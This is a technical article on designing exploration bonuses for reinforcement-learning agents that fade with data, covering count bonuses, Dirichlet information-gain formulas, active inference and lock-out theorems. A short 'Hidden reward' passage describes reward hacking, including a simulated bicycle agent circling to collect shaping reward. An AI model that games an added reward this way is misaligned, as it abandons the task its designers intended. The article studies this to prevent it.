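# Information-gain exploration bonuses that fade with data and do not act as hidden rewards

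## What an exploration bonus is, and when it becomes a hidden reward

An exploration bonus is an extra term that a designer adds to a learning agent's reward, or to the scores it uses to pick actions, so that the agent seeks experience it can learn from. Such bonuses are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far can settle on a poor action and never discover a better one. A bonus can prevent this, but a badly designed one keeps attracting the agent after there is nothing left to learn, which accidentally gives it a second goal. Information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its model from the next observation, is a natural basis for a bonus because it is large when the agent knows little and shrinks as data come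 in.

### An agent with two levers

A machine has two levers, and each pull pays one coin or nothing. The left lever pays half the time and the right lever 80 per cent of the time, but the player does not know these rates and can learn them only by pulling. The player is the *agent*, and its *actions* are pulling left and pulling right. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. This machine has a single state because no pull affects the next. Two machines in separate rooms would make two states, with walking between them as a further action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always pull right". The coins are the *task reward*, which is what the designer wants the agent to collect.

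To compare policies over a long game, the agent adds up its rewards, giving later ones less weight. The *discounted return* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the average discounted return is 8 coins for always pulling right and 5 for always pulling left.

The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over possible models of the machine, given the history of pulls and payoffs. For levers that pay all or nothing, the belief about each lever depends on two numbers, the coins and the blanks so far. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, represent this belief as a Beta distribution, in which the estimated payoff rate after a coins and b blanks is a/(a + b). A designer with no prior reason to favour either lever can credit each with one imaginary coin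 and one imaginary blank, so that both estimates start at one half. The *count* of a lever is its total number of observations, including the imaginary ones, so it starts at 2.

### Why the best record so far is not enough

A greedy agent always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. Suppose the left lever pays with probability 0.5 and the right with probability 0.8. The agent tries each once, and the left pays but the right does not, which has a one-in-five chance of happening on any pull of the right lever. The left estimate is now 2 coins in 3, or 0.67, and the right is 1 in 3, or 0.33, so the agent goes back to the left. With more pulls, the left estimate settles near 0.5, while the right stays at 0.33 because the agent has stopped pulling that lever. The agent would return to the right only if a bad run, such as blanks on the next four pulls, took the left estimate below 0.33. There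 is about an 85 per cent chance that this never happens, in which case the agent misses out on an average of 0.3 coins a pull for as long as it plays.

Without the imaginary observations, the agent is certain to fail once the first two pulls come out this way, because an average of zero can never beat an average that includes a coin. This is the classic case in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a similar example in which the agent fails with probability one quarter, and concludes that a few samples are never enough reason to discard an option that might be the best. Even if the agent first tries each lever several times, the chance that it then abandons the better lever for good is still at least proportional to the gap between the two payoff rates, according to an exercise in *Introduction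 to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

A little foresight does not solve the problem either. Banihashem and colleagues studied a succession of agents who share one history. Each agent makes a fixed number of consecutive pulls and plans them optimally, so it has some reason to experiment for the sake of its own later pulls. Even so, in essentially every instance of the problem, there is a positive probability that the agents stop using the better lever, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time. Greedy choices do work in some problems with helpful structure. For instance, if the two payoff rates sum to a known number, every pull of one lever also gives evidence about the other.

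In principle, an agent could explore without a bonus by planning how it will learn, valuing each pull both for the coin and for how much the result would help later pulls. *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (Dayan and Sejnowski) describes finding that balance as intractable in general. Even a perfect planner of this kind explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total discounted reward, as *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) points out, so with steep discounting it may rationally leave the best option undiscovered. A bonus is a substitute for this planning that takes little computation.

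### How a bonus mends it

Suppose the agent instead chooses by a score equal to the estimate plus β/√n, where n is the number of times the lever has been pulled and β is the *bonus weight*, which converts the bonus into coins. With β = 1 and the same unlucky start, the right lever has given 1 coin in 3 pulls, so it scores 0.333 + 0.577 = 0.911. Suppose the next three pulls of the left lever bring a coin and then two blanks.

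| Left lever's record | Count | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins, 1 blank | 3 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 1.244 |
| 3 coins, 1 blank | 4 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 3 coins, 2 blanks | 5 | 0.600 | 0.447 | 1.047 |
| 3 coins, 3 blanks | 6 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.908 |

After the third of these pulls, the left lever's score drops just below the right lever's 0.911, so the agent tries the right lever again. A greedy agent with the same record would compare 0.5 with 0.333 and stay on the left lever. The bonus keeps the agent from giving up on a lever after one blank, but if it fades too soon, the agent can still stay on the wrong lever for good, a failure known as *lock-out*.

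### Where the idea came from

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) describes a program that received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. For each state and action, the program recorded n, the number of steps since it last took that action in that state, and added ε√n to the reward, where ε is a small constant. The bonus therefore grew until the program tried the action again. Sutton tested the program in a maze where a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Of three programs that had learned the long way round, only the one with the bonus found the shortcut.

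*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment. An earlier design by Schmidhuber had rewarded the agent wherever its predictions failed, so that it would grow "bored" with a situation once it could predict it. But the agent would keep seeking out things that never became predictable, so Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the predictions instead of error. In a simulated world of 100 states, some reacting at random and some by fixed rules, the model's error on the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster with this reward than under random search.

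In 1996, Dayan and Sejnowski based Sutton's bonus on an explicit statistical model of uncertainty. The β/√n form used for the levers above is the one in Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), where it stands in for the width of a confidence interval around the agent's estimates. They count only real tries and assign the highest possible value to anything the agent has never done. They also include the bonus in the equation for long-run value. This raises the value of states that lead to an uncertain action, so the agent will cross a familiar room to reach an unfamiliar lever.

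### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the common arrangement as a sum: the agent receives the task reward plus a weight times the bonus. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes the asymmetry in such schemes, which train the agent on the sum and judge it on the task reward alone. To keep the two from coming apart, a designer may ask that the bonus be:

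- *vanishing*: it tends to zero as data accumulate;
- *preference-blind*: its formula uses only counts and beliefs, and no information about which outcomes the agent should want;
- *policy-preserving*: any policy that is best for task reward plus bonus is also best for the task reward alone.

Each of these properties can hold without the other two. In particular, Bahrpeyma argues that a bonus that fades is not necessarily harmless, because novelty bonuses typically shrink as states grow familiar and can still change the best policy.

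A bonus equal to a lever's estimated payoff divided by its pull count meets only the vanishing condition. It shrinks toward zero as the count grows, but its formula includes the payoff. With this bonus added, a lever with an estimated payoff of 0.5 and a count of 2 scores 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25), beating a lever with an estimated payoff of 0.7 and a count of 100, which scores 0.707 (0.7 + 0.007).

Sutton's bonus is preference-blind, because it depends on elapsed time and not on what the agent wants, but it never fades. In the maze, the program with the bonus earned slightly less than the other programs before the shortcut opened. Sutton concluded that in an unchanging world it would eventually do worse than the same program without a bonus.

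A bonus can preserve the best policy without fading. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that earns a bonus for the discounted change in its closeness to a goal square. The designer must know the goal to write the formula, and the bonus is as large on the hundredth approach as on the first. The best policy stays the same because the bonus is potential-based, so the agent loses by retreating what it gained by approaching.

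Some bonuses have only two of the properties. The count bonus β/√n is vanishing and preference-blind, but it does not preserve the best policy while counts are low. An agent with one pull left has no use for more information, but with β = 1 it would choose a lever at 0.333 with a count of 3 (score 0.911) over one at 0.5 with a count of 100 (score 0.6). A fixed payment of one coin for every pull of either lever is preference-blind and, in an endless game, policy-preserving, but it never vanishes and gives the agent no information.

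### Hidden reward

A *hidden reward* is a lasting influence on the agent's choices that comes from the bonus and not from the task reward. The bonus is meant to change choices while the agent is still learning, as when it sends the agent back to the right lever after a bad first pull. This influence should end when the agent has learned what it needed, and it becomes a hidden reward if it persists.

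The closest published idea to hidden reward is what Lidayan and colleagues call reward-hacking, in which an agent converges on behaviour that maximises the combined reward but harms performance on the real one. Hidden reward is slightly broader, because it also covers a permanent preference for one of two policies that serve the task equally well. Bahrpeyma describes the standard cautionary example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles collecting that reward instead of reaching the goal.

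A hidden reward can arise even with just the two levers. Suppose the bonus is the squared difference between the payoff and the agent's prediction. Once the agent knows both payoff rates exactly, this difference still averages 0.25 on the left lever and 0.16 on the right, because each pull is still random. With bonus weight w, the left lever is worth 0.5 + 0.25w per pull and the right 0.8 + 0.16w. If w is above 10/3, the agent prefers the worse lever, and further play will not change that.

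This bonus fails because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Reducible* uncertainty, which Caron and colleagues and most of the literature call epistemic, is the part that more data would remove, which here is the agent's uncertainty about the payoff rates. *Irreducible*, or aleatoric, uncertainty is randomness in the world that no data removes. After a thousand pulls, the agent will probably know the left lever's rate to within about three percentage points, but it will be no better at guessing whether the next pull pays. Information gain counts only the reducible part, while prediction error includes both, which is also why an agent with a prediction-error bonus can end up watching a television that shows random noise.

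Caron and colleagues therefore ask for bonuses that separate the two kinds and fade once the agent understands its surroundings. They warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. Fading removes the most obvious source of hidden reward but not every source, since an agent may do something irreversible while the bonus is still large.

### Property tests

A programmer who implements a bonus formula needs a way to check in code that it meets general requirements such as "vanishing" and "preference-blind". A conventional test checks one input against one expected output, such as a bonus of 0.5 when β = 1 and the count is 4. A *property test* checks a rule on many generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes the best-known tool for this, also called QuickCheck. The programmer writes the rule as a small function that returns true or false,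 and the tool runs it on 100 random inputs by default and reports any input that breaks the rule.

Claessen and Hughes's first example is a function that reverses a list. One rule is that reversing twice gives back the original list. Another is that reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. When they deliberately wrote the second rule with the lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first try, [2] and [-2, 1]. For the count bonus, a comparable rule would be that the value is always smaller at n + 1 than at n. For preference-blindness, the test might swap which outcome the agent wants, coin or blank, and check that the bonus stays the same.

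Passing a hundred generated tests doesn't prove that a function is correct, and the strength of the evidence depends on the cases generated. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and all 100 cases passed, but 43 per cent of them used the empty list, where almost nothing can go wrong. In a second run, only 19 cases involved a list with more than one element. Random lists are rarely in order unless they are very short, so requiring ordered lists had filtered out nearly all the useful cases. The remedy was to write a generator that produced ordered lists directly. A test of an exploration bonus can go wrong in the same way. If every generated belief has counts in the thousands, the bonus is always close to zero, and a check that it stays small will pass whatever the formula does at a count of 2.

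## Computing information gain from counts

The bonus β/√n uses the number of pulls as a rough stand-in for uncertainty. Information gain measures uncertainty directly, and a short formula gives its exact value if the agent stores its belief as counts.

### Two forms of the same quantity

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the agent's model, such as a lever's payoff rate, q(θ) for the agent's belief about them, and o for the next observation. Averaging the predictions p(o | θ) over this belief gives the agent's overall prediction p(o). The expected information gain is the *mutual information* between θ and o, which is the average value of

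ln [ p(θ, o) / (q(θ) p(o)) ].

If θ and o are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so seeing o tells the agent nothing about θ.

The joint probability p(θ, o) factors in two ways. It equals p(o) q(θ | o), where q(θ | o) is the belief after seeing o. Substituting this cancels p(o) and leaves the expected change in belief:

I(θ; o) = Σ p(o) KL[ q(θ | o) ‖ q(θ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The joint probability also equals q(θ) p(o | θ). Substituting this instead leaves the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

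I(θ; o) = H[ p(o) ] − E[ H[ p(o | θ) ] ].

E is an average over the belief. H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin toss has ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of entropy, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose an agent knows that a lever pays out a coin either 50 or 80 per cent of the time and thinks the two rates equally likely. It then predicts a coin with probability 0.65, and this prediction has an entropy of 0.647 nats. The entropies at the two candidate rates are 0.693 and 0.500 nats, which average 0.597. The expected information gain from one pull is the difference, about 0.051 nats. Averaging the KL divergence of the new belief from the old gives the same result. A coin raises the probability of the 80 per cent rate from 0.5 to 0.615, a divergence of 0.027 nats, while no coin lowers it to 0.286, a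 divergence of 0.095 nats. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, these divergences average 0.051 nats.

The average entropy of the predictions is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew θ, so subtracting it from the entropy of the average prediction removes the irreducible uncertainty. Because entropy is never negative, the gain from one observation cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, which is at most ln m for m possible outcomes.

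### A belief stored as counts

The Beta distribution covers levers that either pay or don't. For more than two outcomes, the usual choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, a belief about a list of probabilities θ₁, …, θₘ that sum to 1. It has one positive number aᵢ for each outcome, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(aᵢ − 1). The aᵢ behave as counts. They start as the pseudo-observations of the prior, and seeing outcome i adds 1 to aᵢ. If N is the sum of the aᵢ, the estimated probability of outcome i is pᵢ = aᵢ/N.

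An agent that moves between states keeps one such list for each state and action, with the possible next states as the outcomes. After eight observations, real or imaginary, of what happens when it steps forward in a corridor, the list might be (6, 1, 1), for six arrivals in the next room, one failure to move and one slip into a side room. An agent that cannot see its state directly also needs a table for how states produce observations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes these entries as counts of how often the agent has inferred each combination of state and outcome.

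### The exact formula

For a Dirichlet belief, the expected information gain from one observation is

I = Σ pᵢ [ψ(aᵢ + 1) − ln aᵢ] − [ψ(N + 1) − ln N].

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives this closed form and credits it to a 2019 paper by Lu and Van Roy. Here ψ is the digamma function, which most numerical libraries include. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant of about 0.577. The constant cancels in the formula, so whole-number counts need only fractions and logarithms. With counts (1, 1), the outcomes contribute 1 and the total contributes 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807, so the gain is 1 − 0.807 = 0.193 nats. For the corridor's counts (6, 1, 1), the gain is 0.105 nats.

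The formula follows from the entropy form. Since pᵢ = aᵢ/N, the average prediction has entropy ln N − Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ. The average entropy of the predictions is minus the sum over outcomes of the average of θᵢ ln θᵢ under the belief. Waldeck (2026) proves in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* that multiplying a Dirichlet density by θᵢ gives pᵢ times the density with one extra count on outcome i. Under any Dirichlet belief, the average of ln θᵢ is ψ of that outcome's count minus ψ of the total count. The average of θᵢ ln θᵢ is therefore pᵢ[ψ(aᵢ + 1) − ψ(N + 1)], and the average entropy is ψ(N + 1) − Σ pᵢ ψ(aᵢ + 1). Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives the formula.

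Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, break the gain down by outcome. Seeing outcome i changes the belief by ln(N/aᵢ) + ψ(aᵢ + 1) − ψ(N + 1) nats. For a lever with one coin and two blanks on its record, another coin would give a gain of 0.265 nats and another blank only 0.072, because a coin would be more surprising. The expected gain is 0.137 nats, the average of these weighted by their estimated probabilities of one third and two thirds. A designer can give the agent this expected gain as a bonus before the pull or the realised gain after it. The two are equal on average under the agent's own estimates.

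To keep updates simple, many programs approximate the belief by treating the parameters and future observations as independent. Waldeck points out that this makes the novelty bonus exactly zero at every count, because independent quantities have no mutual information. To avoid this, for each imagined outcome, a program can add one count and compare the updated belief with the current one.

### A bound and an approximation

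The exact formula does not make it obvious how quickly the gain falls. Kandemir and Çelikok derive an upper bound from a third way of writing it, as the average divergence of the possible θ from the average prediction p. Because ln u is never more than u − 1, this divergence is at most Σ (θᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The average of (θᵢ − pᵢ)² is the Dirichlet variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(N + 1). Dividing by pᵢ and summing over m outcomes gives

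I ≤ (m − 1)/(N + 1).

They also prove that the gain is at least (m − 1)/(6N) if every count is at least 1. The gain therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, which is faster than β/√n. Their regret results show that this can be fast enough to cause lock-out.

Programs for discrete active inference often use an approximation instead. Wu and colleagues obtain it by replacing ψ(x + 1) with ln x + 1/(2x). The logarithms cancel, and since pᵢ/aᵢ is always 1/N, what remains is m/(2N) − 1/(2N), or

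I ≈ (m − 1)/(2N).

The approximation provably overestimates the exact gain, by at most Σ(1/aᵢ)/(12N). The error is small once every outcome has a few counts, but larger when some outcome is rare, because the approximation depends only on the total count. For example, counts of (10, 10) and (19, 1) both give 0.025, while the exact gains are 0.0244 and 0.0211.

The table is for a lever that gives a reward half the time, as the agent's evidence grows and its estimate stays at one half. All values are in nats.

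| Counts | Entropy of next outcome | Average entropy of predictions | Exact information gain | Approximation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| (10, 10) | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.0244 | 0.0250 | 0.0476 |
| (100, 100) | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

The information gain falls by a factor of about 77 from the first row to the last, while the entropy of the next outcome, which includes the irreducible uncertainty, does not change.

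### Expected free energy

*Active inference* is a theory, with roots in neuroscience, that treats perception, learning and action as inference in a single probabilistic model. An active inference agent scores each possible plan by its *expected free energy*, G, and favours plans with a low score. For one step ahead, Friston and colleagues write G as

G = − novelty − state information gain − expected log preference.

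Novelty is the information gain about parameters, computed from the Dirichlet counts. State information gain, also called *salience* in the active inference literature, is how much the observation is expected to reveal about the current hidden state. The preferences are a fixed probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent should seek, so an outcome's log preference acts as its task reward.

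Novelty is measured in nats and the task reward in coins. Kandemir and Çelikok connect them by setting the log preference for a reward r to βr plus a constant, where β is a number called the precision (not the β in β/√n). Dividing G by β converts everything to coins, so the bonus weight on information is 1/β. The theory does not fix β, so the designer has to choose it. With β = 4, a lever with counts (1, 1) has a novelty bonus of 0.193/4, or about 0.05 coins.

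Papers also write G in a form that makes the bonus harder to see. Waldeck, for example, starts from "risk" plus "ambiguity" minus novelty. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes or states lie from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is the average entropy of observations once the state is known. Friston and colleagues define risk over outcomes, which gives the same total as the earlier form. State information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and the risk term combines that entropy with the preferences. A designer who wants to check that the bonus doesn't depend on preferences should therefore use the form that keeps novelty, state information gain and preferences separate.

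### Why state information gain can persist

Knowledge of a fixed parameter, such as a payoff rate, accumulates. A hidden state can change, and each change gives the agent something new to learn. Suppose a lamp is set on or off with equal probability, independently each round, and a sensor reports its state correctly 90 per cent of the time. The agent knows these probabilities, so novelty is zero. In every round, a reading still provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the lamp. If the lamp never changed, the gain would fade as repeated readings revealed its state.

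Persistent state information gain is useful when the task depends on the state. Friston and colleagues simulate an agent that must choose correctly from three coloured balls and can see a ball's colour only by looking at it. If the colours change between trials, the agent has to look again each time, however well it knows the rule. But the term also rewards looking when nothing in the task depends on what the agent sees.

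Kandemir and Çelikok analyse the case in which every observation reveals the state exactly, so the state information gain equals the entropy of the predicted next state. One step ahead, this is the average entropy of the predictions plus the novelty. As data accumulate, the novelty goes to zero and, for an exact model of the states, the average entropy converges to the true randomness of the transition. The state information gain therefore vanishes only if the transition is deterministic. For a door that opens onto one of two rooms with equal probability, the figures are the same as for the lever in the table, and the state information gain is 0.693 nats at every count.

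### Counting novelty twice

When observations reveal the state, the state information gain already includes novelty, so adding a separate novelty term counts it twice. With counts (1, 1), the door's state information gain of 0.693 nats consists of 0.500 nats of average entropy and 0.193 nats of novelty. Adding novelty again gives 0.886 nats. This total falls to 0.718 at (10, 10) and 0.696 at (100, 100). A bonus weight of 1/β therefore doubles to 2/β for novelty, which fades with data, while the weight on average entropy remains 1/β. Kandemir and Çelikok include this double count in the active inference agent they analyse because standard versions of the theory add parameter information gain as a separate term. They report that counting novelty once would not change their results.

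Whether the state information gain and the novelty term overlap depends on which parameters the novelty term covers. The information an observation gives about two unknowns equals its information about the first, plus its information about the second once the first is known. Friston and colleagues' formula follows this rule for the parameters that link states to observations. Its novelty term treats the state as known, so the two terms don't overlap. By the same rule, a separate novelty term for transition probabilities should be zero. If the agent already knows which state it has reached, the observation adds nothing about the probability of reaching it, so the state information gain already contains any information the observation gives about transitions.

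An experiment by Waldeck illustrates the overlap. On a small grid, an agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal half the time or an unmapped detour that reaches it reliably. Waldeck's planner rewards the entropy of the predicted next state and, separately, the novelty of transitions. It took the detour in all 300 episodes with both terms, in all 300 without the novelty term, and in 298 without the entropy term. When Waldeck removed both terms and the novelty term for observations, the planner never took the detour. Either term was enough, as one would expect if both contain novelty. But the entropy term can also work without learning. When Waldeck froze the transition counts at their starting values, the full planner still reached the goal every time, because the most uncertain route happened to be the detour.

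A formula can contain a factor of two without counting novelty twice. Waldeck's objective also contains the entropy of the average observation minus twice the novelty about observation parameters. With counts (1, 1), this is 0.693 − 2 × 0.193 = 0.307. The average entropy minus the novelty, 0.500 − 0.193, gives the same number, because the average entropy equals the entropy of the average observation minus the novelty. To check a formula for double counting, a programmer can rewrite every entropy of an average prediction as average entropy plus novelty and count how many times novelty appears.

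A planner can also overcount information gain in plans with several steps. The first pull of a lever with counts (1, 1) has an expected information gain of 0.193 nats. Whatever the outcome, the second pull then has an expected gain of 0.137 nats, for a total of 0.330. A planner that uses the current counts for both pulls computes a total of 0.386. Waldeck's planner holds the counts fixed within a plan, and limits the resulting error by replanning after every real step.

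Wu and colleagues address the same problem in teams of robots that share one belief. If every robot scores its plan under the shared counts, they all head for the same unexplored area, and each counts the full gain from exploring it. To correct this, each robot announces the counts it expects to add, and the next robot includes them in N before computing its own bonus. Under the approximation (m − 1)/(2N), only the number of planned visits matters. When that number is fixed in advance, the correction adds no further error.

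### The novelty term in pymdp

*pymdp* (2022) describes a Python library for simulating active inference agents with categorical and Dirichlet models. According to the library's current documentation, the planning function `update_posterior_policies` has a separate switch for each part of expected free energy. Preferences (`use_utility`) and state information gain (`use_states_info_gain`) are on by default, while parameter information gain (`use_param_info_gain`) is off. The defaults therefore include the information term that can persist and omit the one that fades. A designer who wants only a fading bonus has to turn state information gain off and parameter information gain on.

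In a pymdp tutorial, agents explore a 7-by-7 grid with preferences turned off and both information terms turned on. In the part on learning transitions, the agents update their counts only at the end of each 50-step block, so the novelty of a given move cannot fall within a block.

A programmer can't tell from the switch's name whether the code uses the exact formula or an approximation, but can find out by computing the novelty of one observation from a known state with counts (1, 1). The exact formula gives 0.193, the approximation gives 0.25, and an approximation that omits the factor of ½ gives 0.5. The choice matters for the tutorial's prior, which assigns 1/49 of a count to each of 49 possible next squares. The exact gain from the first observation is then about 2.9 nats, but the approximation (m − 1)/(2N) gives 24, far above the maximum of ln 49, or 3.9 nats.

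## How fast the bonus falls and how much it pays in total

A bonus that fades too soon leaves an agent stuck with its early mistakes, and one that fades too slowly keeps drawing it away from a better action. Most of the theory concerns two rates of decay, 1/√N and 1/N, where N is the count.

Bonuses with strong long-run guarantees usually fall as 1/√N. Strehl and Littman's bonus, for example, is β/√N. UCB (upper confidence bound) methods, which pick the action with the highest plausible value, also use such bonuses. UCBVI, one of these methods for problems with many states, adds 7HL/√N, where H is the number of steps in an episode and L is a logarithmic factor.

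Raw information gain falls as 1/N, and so does a Bayesian bonus that Kolter and Ng proposed in 2009.

### Why errors shrink only as 1/√N

Suppose a lever pays one coin half the time and nothing otherwise, so a single payoff has variance 0.25. Variances of independent payoffs add, so the total from N pulls has variance 0.25N and the average has variance 0.25/N. The typical error of the average is the square root of this, 0.5/√N, which falls from 0.05 after 100 pulls to 0.005 after 10,000. Between the same two points, a novelty of 1/(2N) falls from 0.005 to 0.00005 nats. Novelty therefore shrinks in proportion to the square of the error, and a bonus proportional to novelty soon becomes too small to make up for an estimate that is low by chance.

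A larger weight only delays the point at which the bonus falls below the typical error. With weight w, the bonus w/(2N) equals the typical error 0.5/√N when N = w², so raising the weight from 1 to 10 moves that point from the first pull to the hundredth.

Kandemir and Çelikok state the mismatch as a lemma. They call a bonus *valid* if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the amount by which the agent underestimates the value of what comes next. Valid bonuses keep the agent's scores optimistic, so bad luck alone rarely makes it give up on a good action. The lemma covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where the next state's value has variance at least νH² for some fraction ν. At any sufficiently large count N fixed in advance, the agent's estimate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of being too low by H√ν/(8√N) or more. A bonus that is always smaller than this amount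 falls short with at least that probability, which is too often for it to be valid. Novelty is at most X/(N + 1) for X states, so it drops below this amount once N reaches 64X²/(νH²).

### The lock-out theorem

Kandemir and Çelikok then prove that this mismatch can cause lock-out. In their example, the agent begins each episode by choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always leads to slightly less than half a coin. The risky action leads to one coin or nothing with equal probability, so it is slightly better on average. The agent always takes the action with the higher score, and its bonus is novelty times a fixed weight.

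Suppose the weight is 1 and the prior contains one imaginary visit to a state worth one coin. The formulas in the proof then set the safe payment at 0.4969 coins, 1/320 below the risky average. They also set a threshold of 800 risky choices, at which the bonuses and the prior together add at most 0.0063 to the risky action's score. If at most 390 of those 800 choices paid, the risky average is at most 0.4875 and the risky score at most 0.4938, below the safe score. The agent then never makes a risky choice again, because only another risky choice could change the risky score. The chance of 390 or fewer payments in 800 is about 25 per cent. For every weight, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1/24 that the agent permanently stops choosing the better action.

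The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the total task reward an agent gives up compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. Here, a locked-out agent loses only 1/320 of a coin per episode, but the loss never ends, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

At weight 10, the threshold in the example rises to 53,792 risky choices and the difference between the actions shrinks to 1/2,624 of a coin. A designer who knows the smallest difference that matters can therefore choose a weight large enough to make lock-out unlikely. But no single weight is enough for every problem. To keep regret growing no faster than √K over K episodes, the weight on novelty must grow at least as fast as √K, unless the prior is extremely optimistic.

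The theorem also applies to novelty raised to any power above one half, and a similar argument covers bonuses proportional to the variance of the belief. Powers below one half have the opposite problem, because the bonus fades so slowly that regret can grow faster than √K. At exactly one half, a constant weight still leaves some risk of lock-out. In one version of the example, lock-out occurs if the first 64 risky choices all fail, which has probability 2⁻⁶⁴. A weight that grows with the logarithm of the problem's length makes this risk negligible.

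The active inference agent that Kandemir and Çelikok analyse chooses actions at random, giving every action some probability and higher-scoring actions more. This avoids lock-out because the agent never abandons the better action. At a fixed precision, however, it also keeps taking the worse one, so its regret still grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Kolter and Ng found a form of the problem in 2009. They proved, as Kandemir and Çelikok report, that an agent using their 1/N bonus behaves much like an ideal Bayesian planner. They also proved that a bonus falling faster than 1/√N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps. Both results can hold because even an ideal Bayesian planner may never discover the best action.

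### Taking the square root

If novelty behaves like a squared error, its square root should behave like an error. Kandemir and Çelikok make this precise with Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the averages of a quantity can differ between two probability distributions. The limit is the quantity's range times the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Averaged over a Dirichlet belief, this gives

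variance of the predicted next value ≤ ½ × range² × novelty.

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent assigns to possible next states. For a lever with counts (10, 10) that pays one coin or nothing, the range is 1 and the novelty is 0.0244 nats. The inequality limits the variance to at most 0.0122, and the actual variance is 0.0119.

The *calibrated* bonus is 2 × range × √(ℓ × novelty), plus a smaller term proportional to ℓ/N, where ℓ is a confidence factor that grows only logarithmically. This bonus gives more coins per nat as information becomes scarcer. The increase is about tenfold as the count N rises from 100 to 10,000, which no constant precision can achieve.

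With this bonus, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over a long run of T steps is at most of order

H^(3/2) √(ΓXAT),

where A is the number of actions and Γ is the largest number of next states that any one action can lead to. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles the bound, so the average loss per step halves.

Information gain still has no advantage over counting in this setting. The main term of the calibrated bonus is within a constant factor of a count bonus that also accounts for the number of different next states seen so far. Bayes-UCBVI, which uses an optimistic quantile of the agent's belief about the next value, has a bound smaller by a factor of √Γ. Kandemir and Çelikok find an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI only when the goals change in response to the agent's data. The calibrated bonus is also not strictly preference-blind, because the range of values depends on the task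 reward.

### How much curiosity is sufficient

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, look for a weight large enough to guarantee both learning and good performance. Their agent chooses the query x that maximises

βₜ × information gain − expected penalty,

where a query is any action or measurement, and the penalty estimates how far its outcome falls short of the ideal. The "curiosity coefficient" βₜ is a bonus weight that can change over time. Their *sufficient curiosity* condition is

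βₜ ≥ minimum over x of (expected penalty of x ÷ information gain from x).

For at least one query, the information gain multiplied by the weight must be at least as large as the expected penalty. If the query with the best ratio of gain to penalty has a gain of 0.001 nats and a penalty of 0.01, the weight must be at least 10. If the gain falls to 0.0001 nats and the penalty stays the same, the weight must be at least 100.

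For a discrete set of possible models, they prove that the probability the agent assigns to wrong models falls to ε within about βH₀/(Aε) steps. H₀ is the entropy of the prior, and β is the largest weight used. A measures how much worse the expected penalty is under the wrong models than under the true one, at the queries the agent makes. The proof bounds the average over the run, so it guarantees a low probability at some step but not necessarily at the last one.

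The guarantee depends heavily on the requirement that A be positive. In the lock-out example, the safe action gives the same reward whatever the truth about the risky one, so an agent that takes only the safe action has A = 0 and the guarantee does not apply. Sufficient curiosity alone therefore does not rule out lock-out.

A second theorem bounds regret when a Gaussian process, a standard model of smooth unknown functions, describes how outcomes depend on the query. The bound grows with the largest weight and with the accumulated mismatch between estimated and true penalties. In a one-dimensional test, Li and colleagues ran weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6 five times each. Among weights that gave sufficient curiosity, smaller ones led to lower regret, because large ones made the agent use queries to gather information it did not need.

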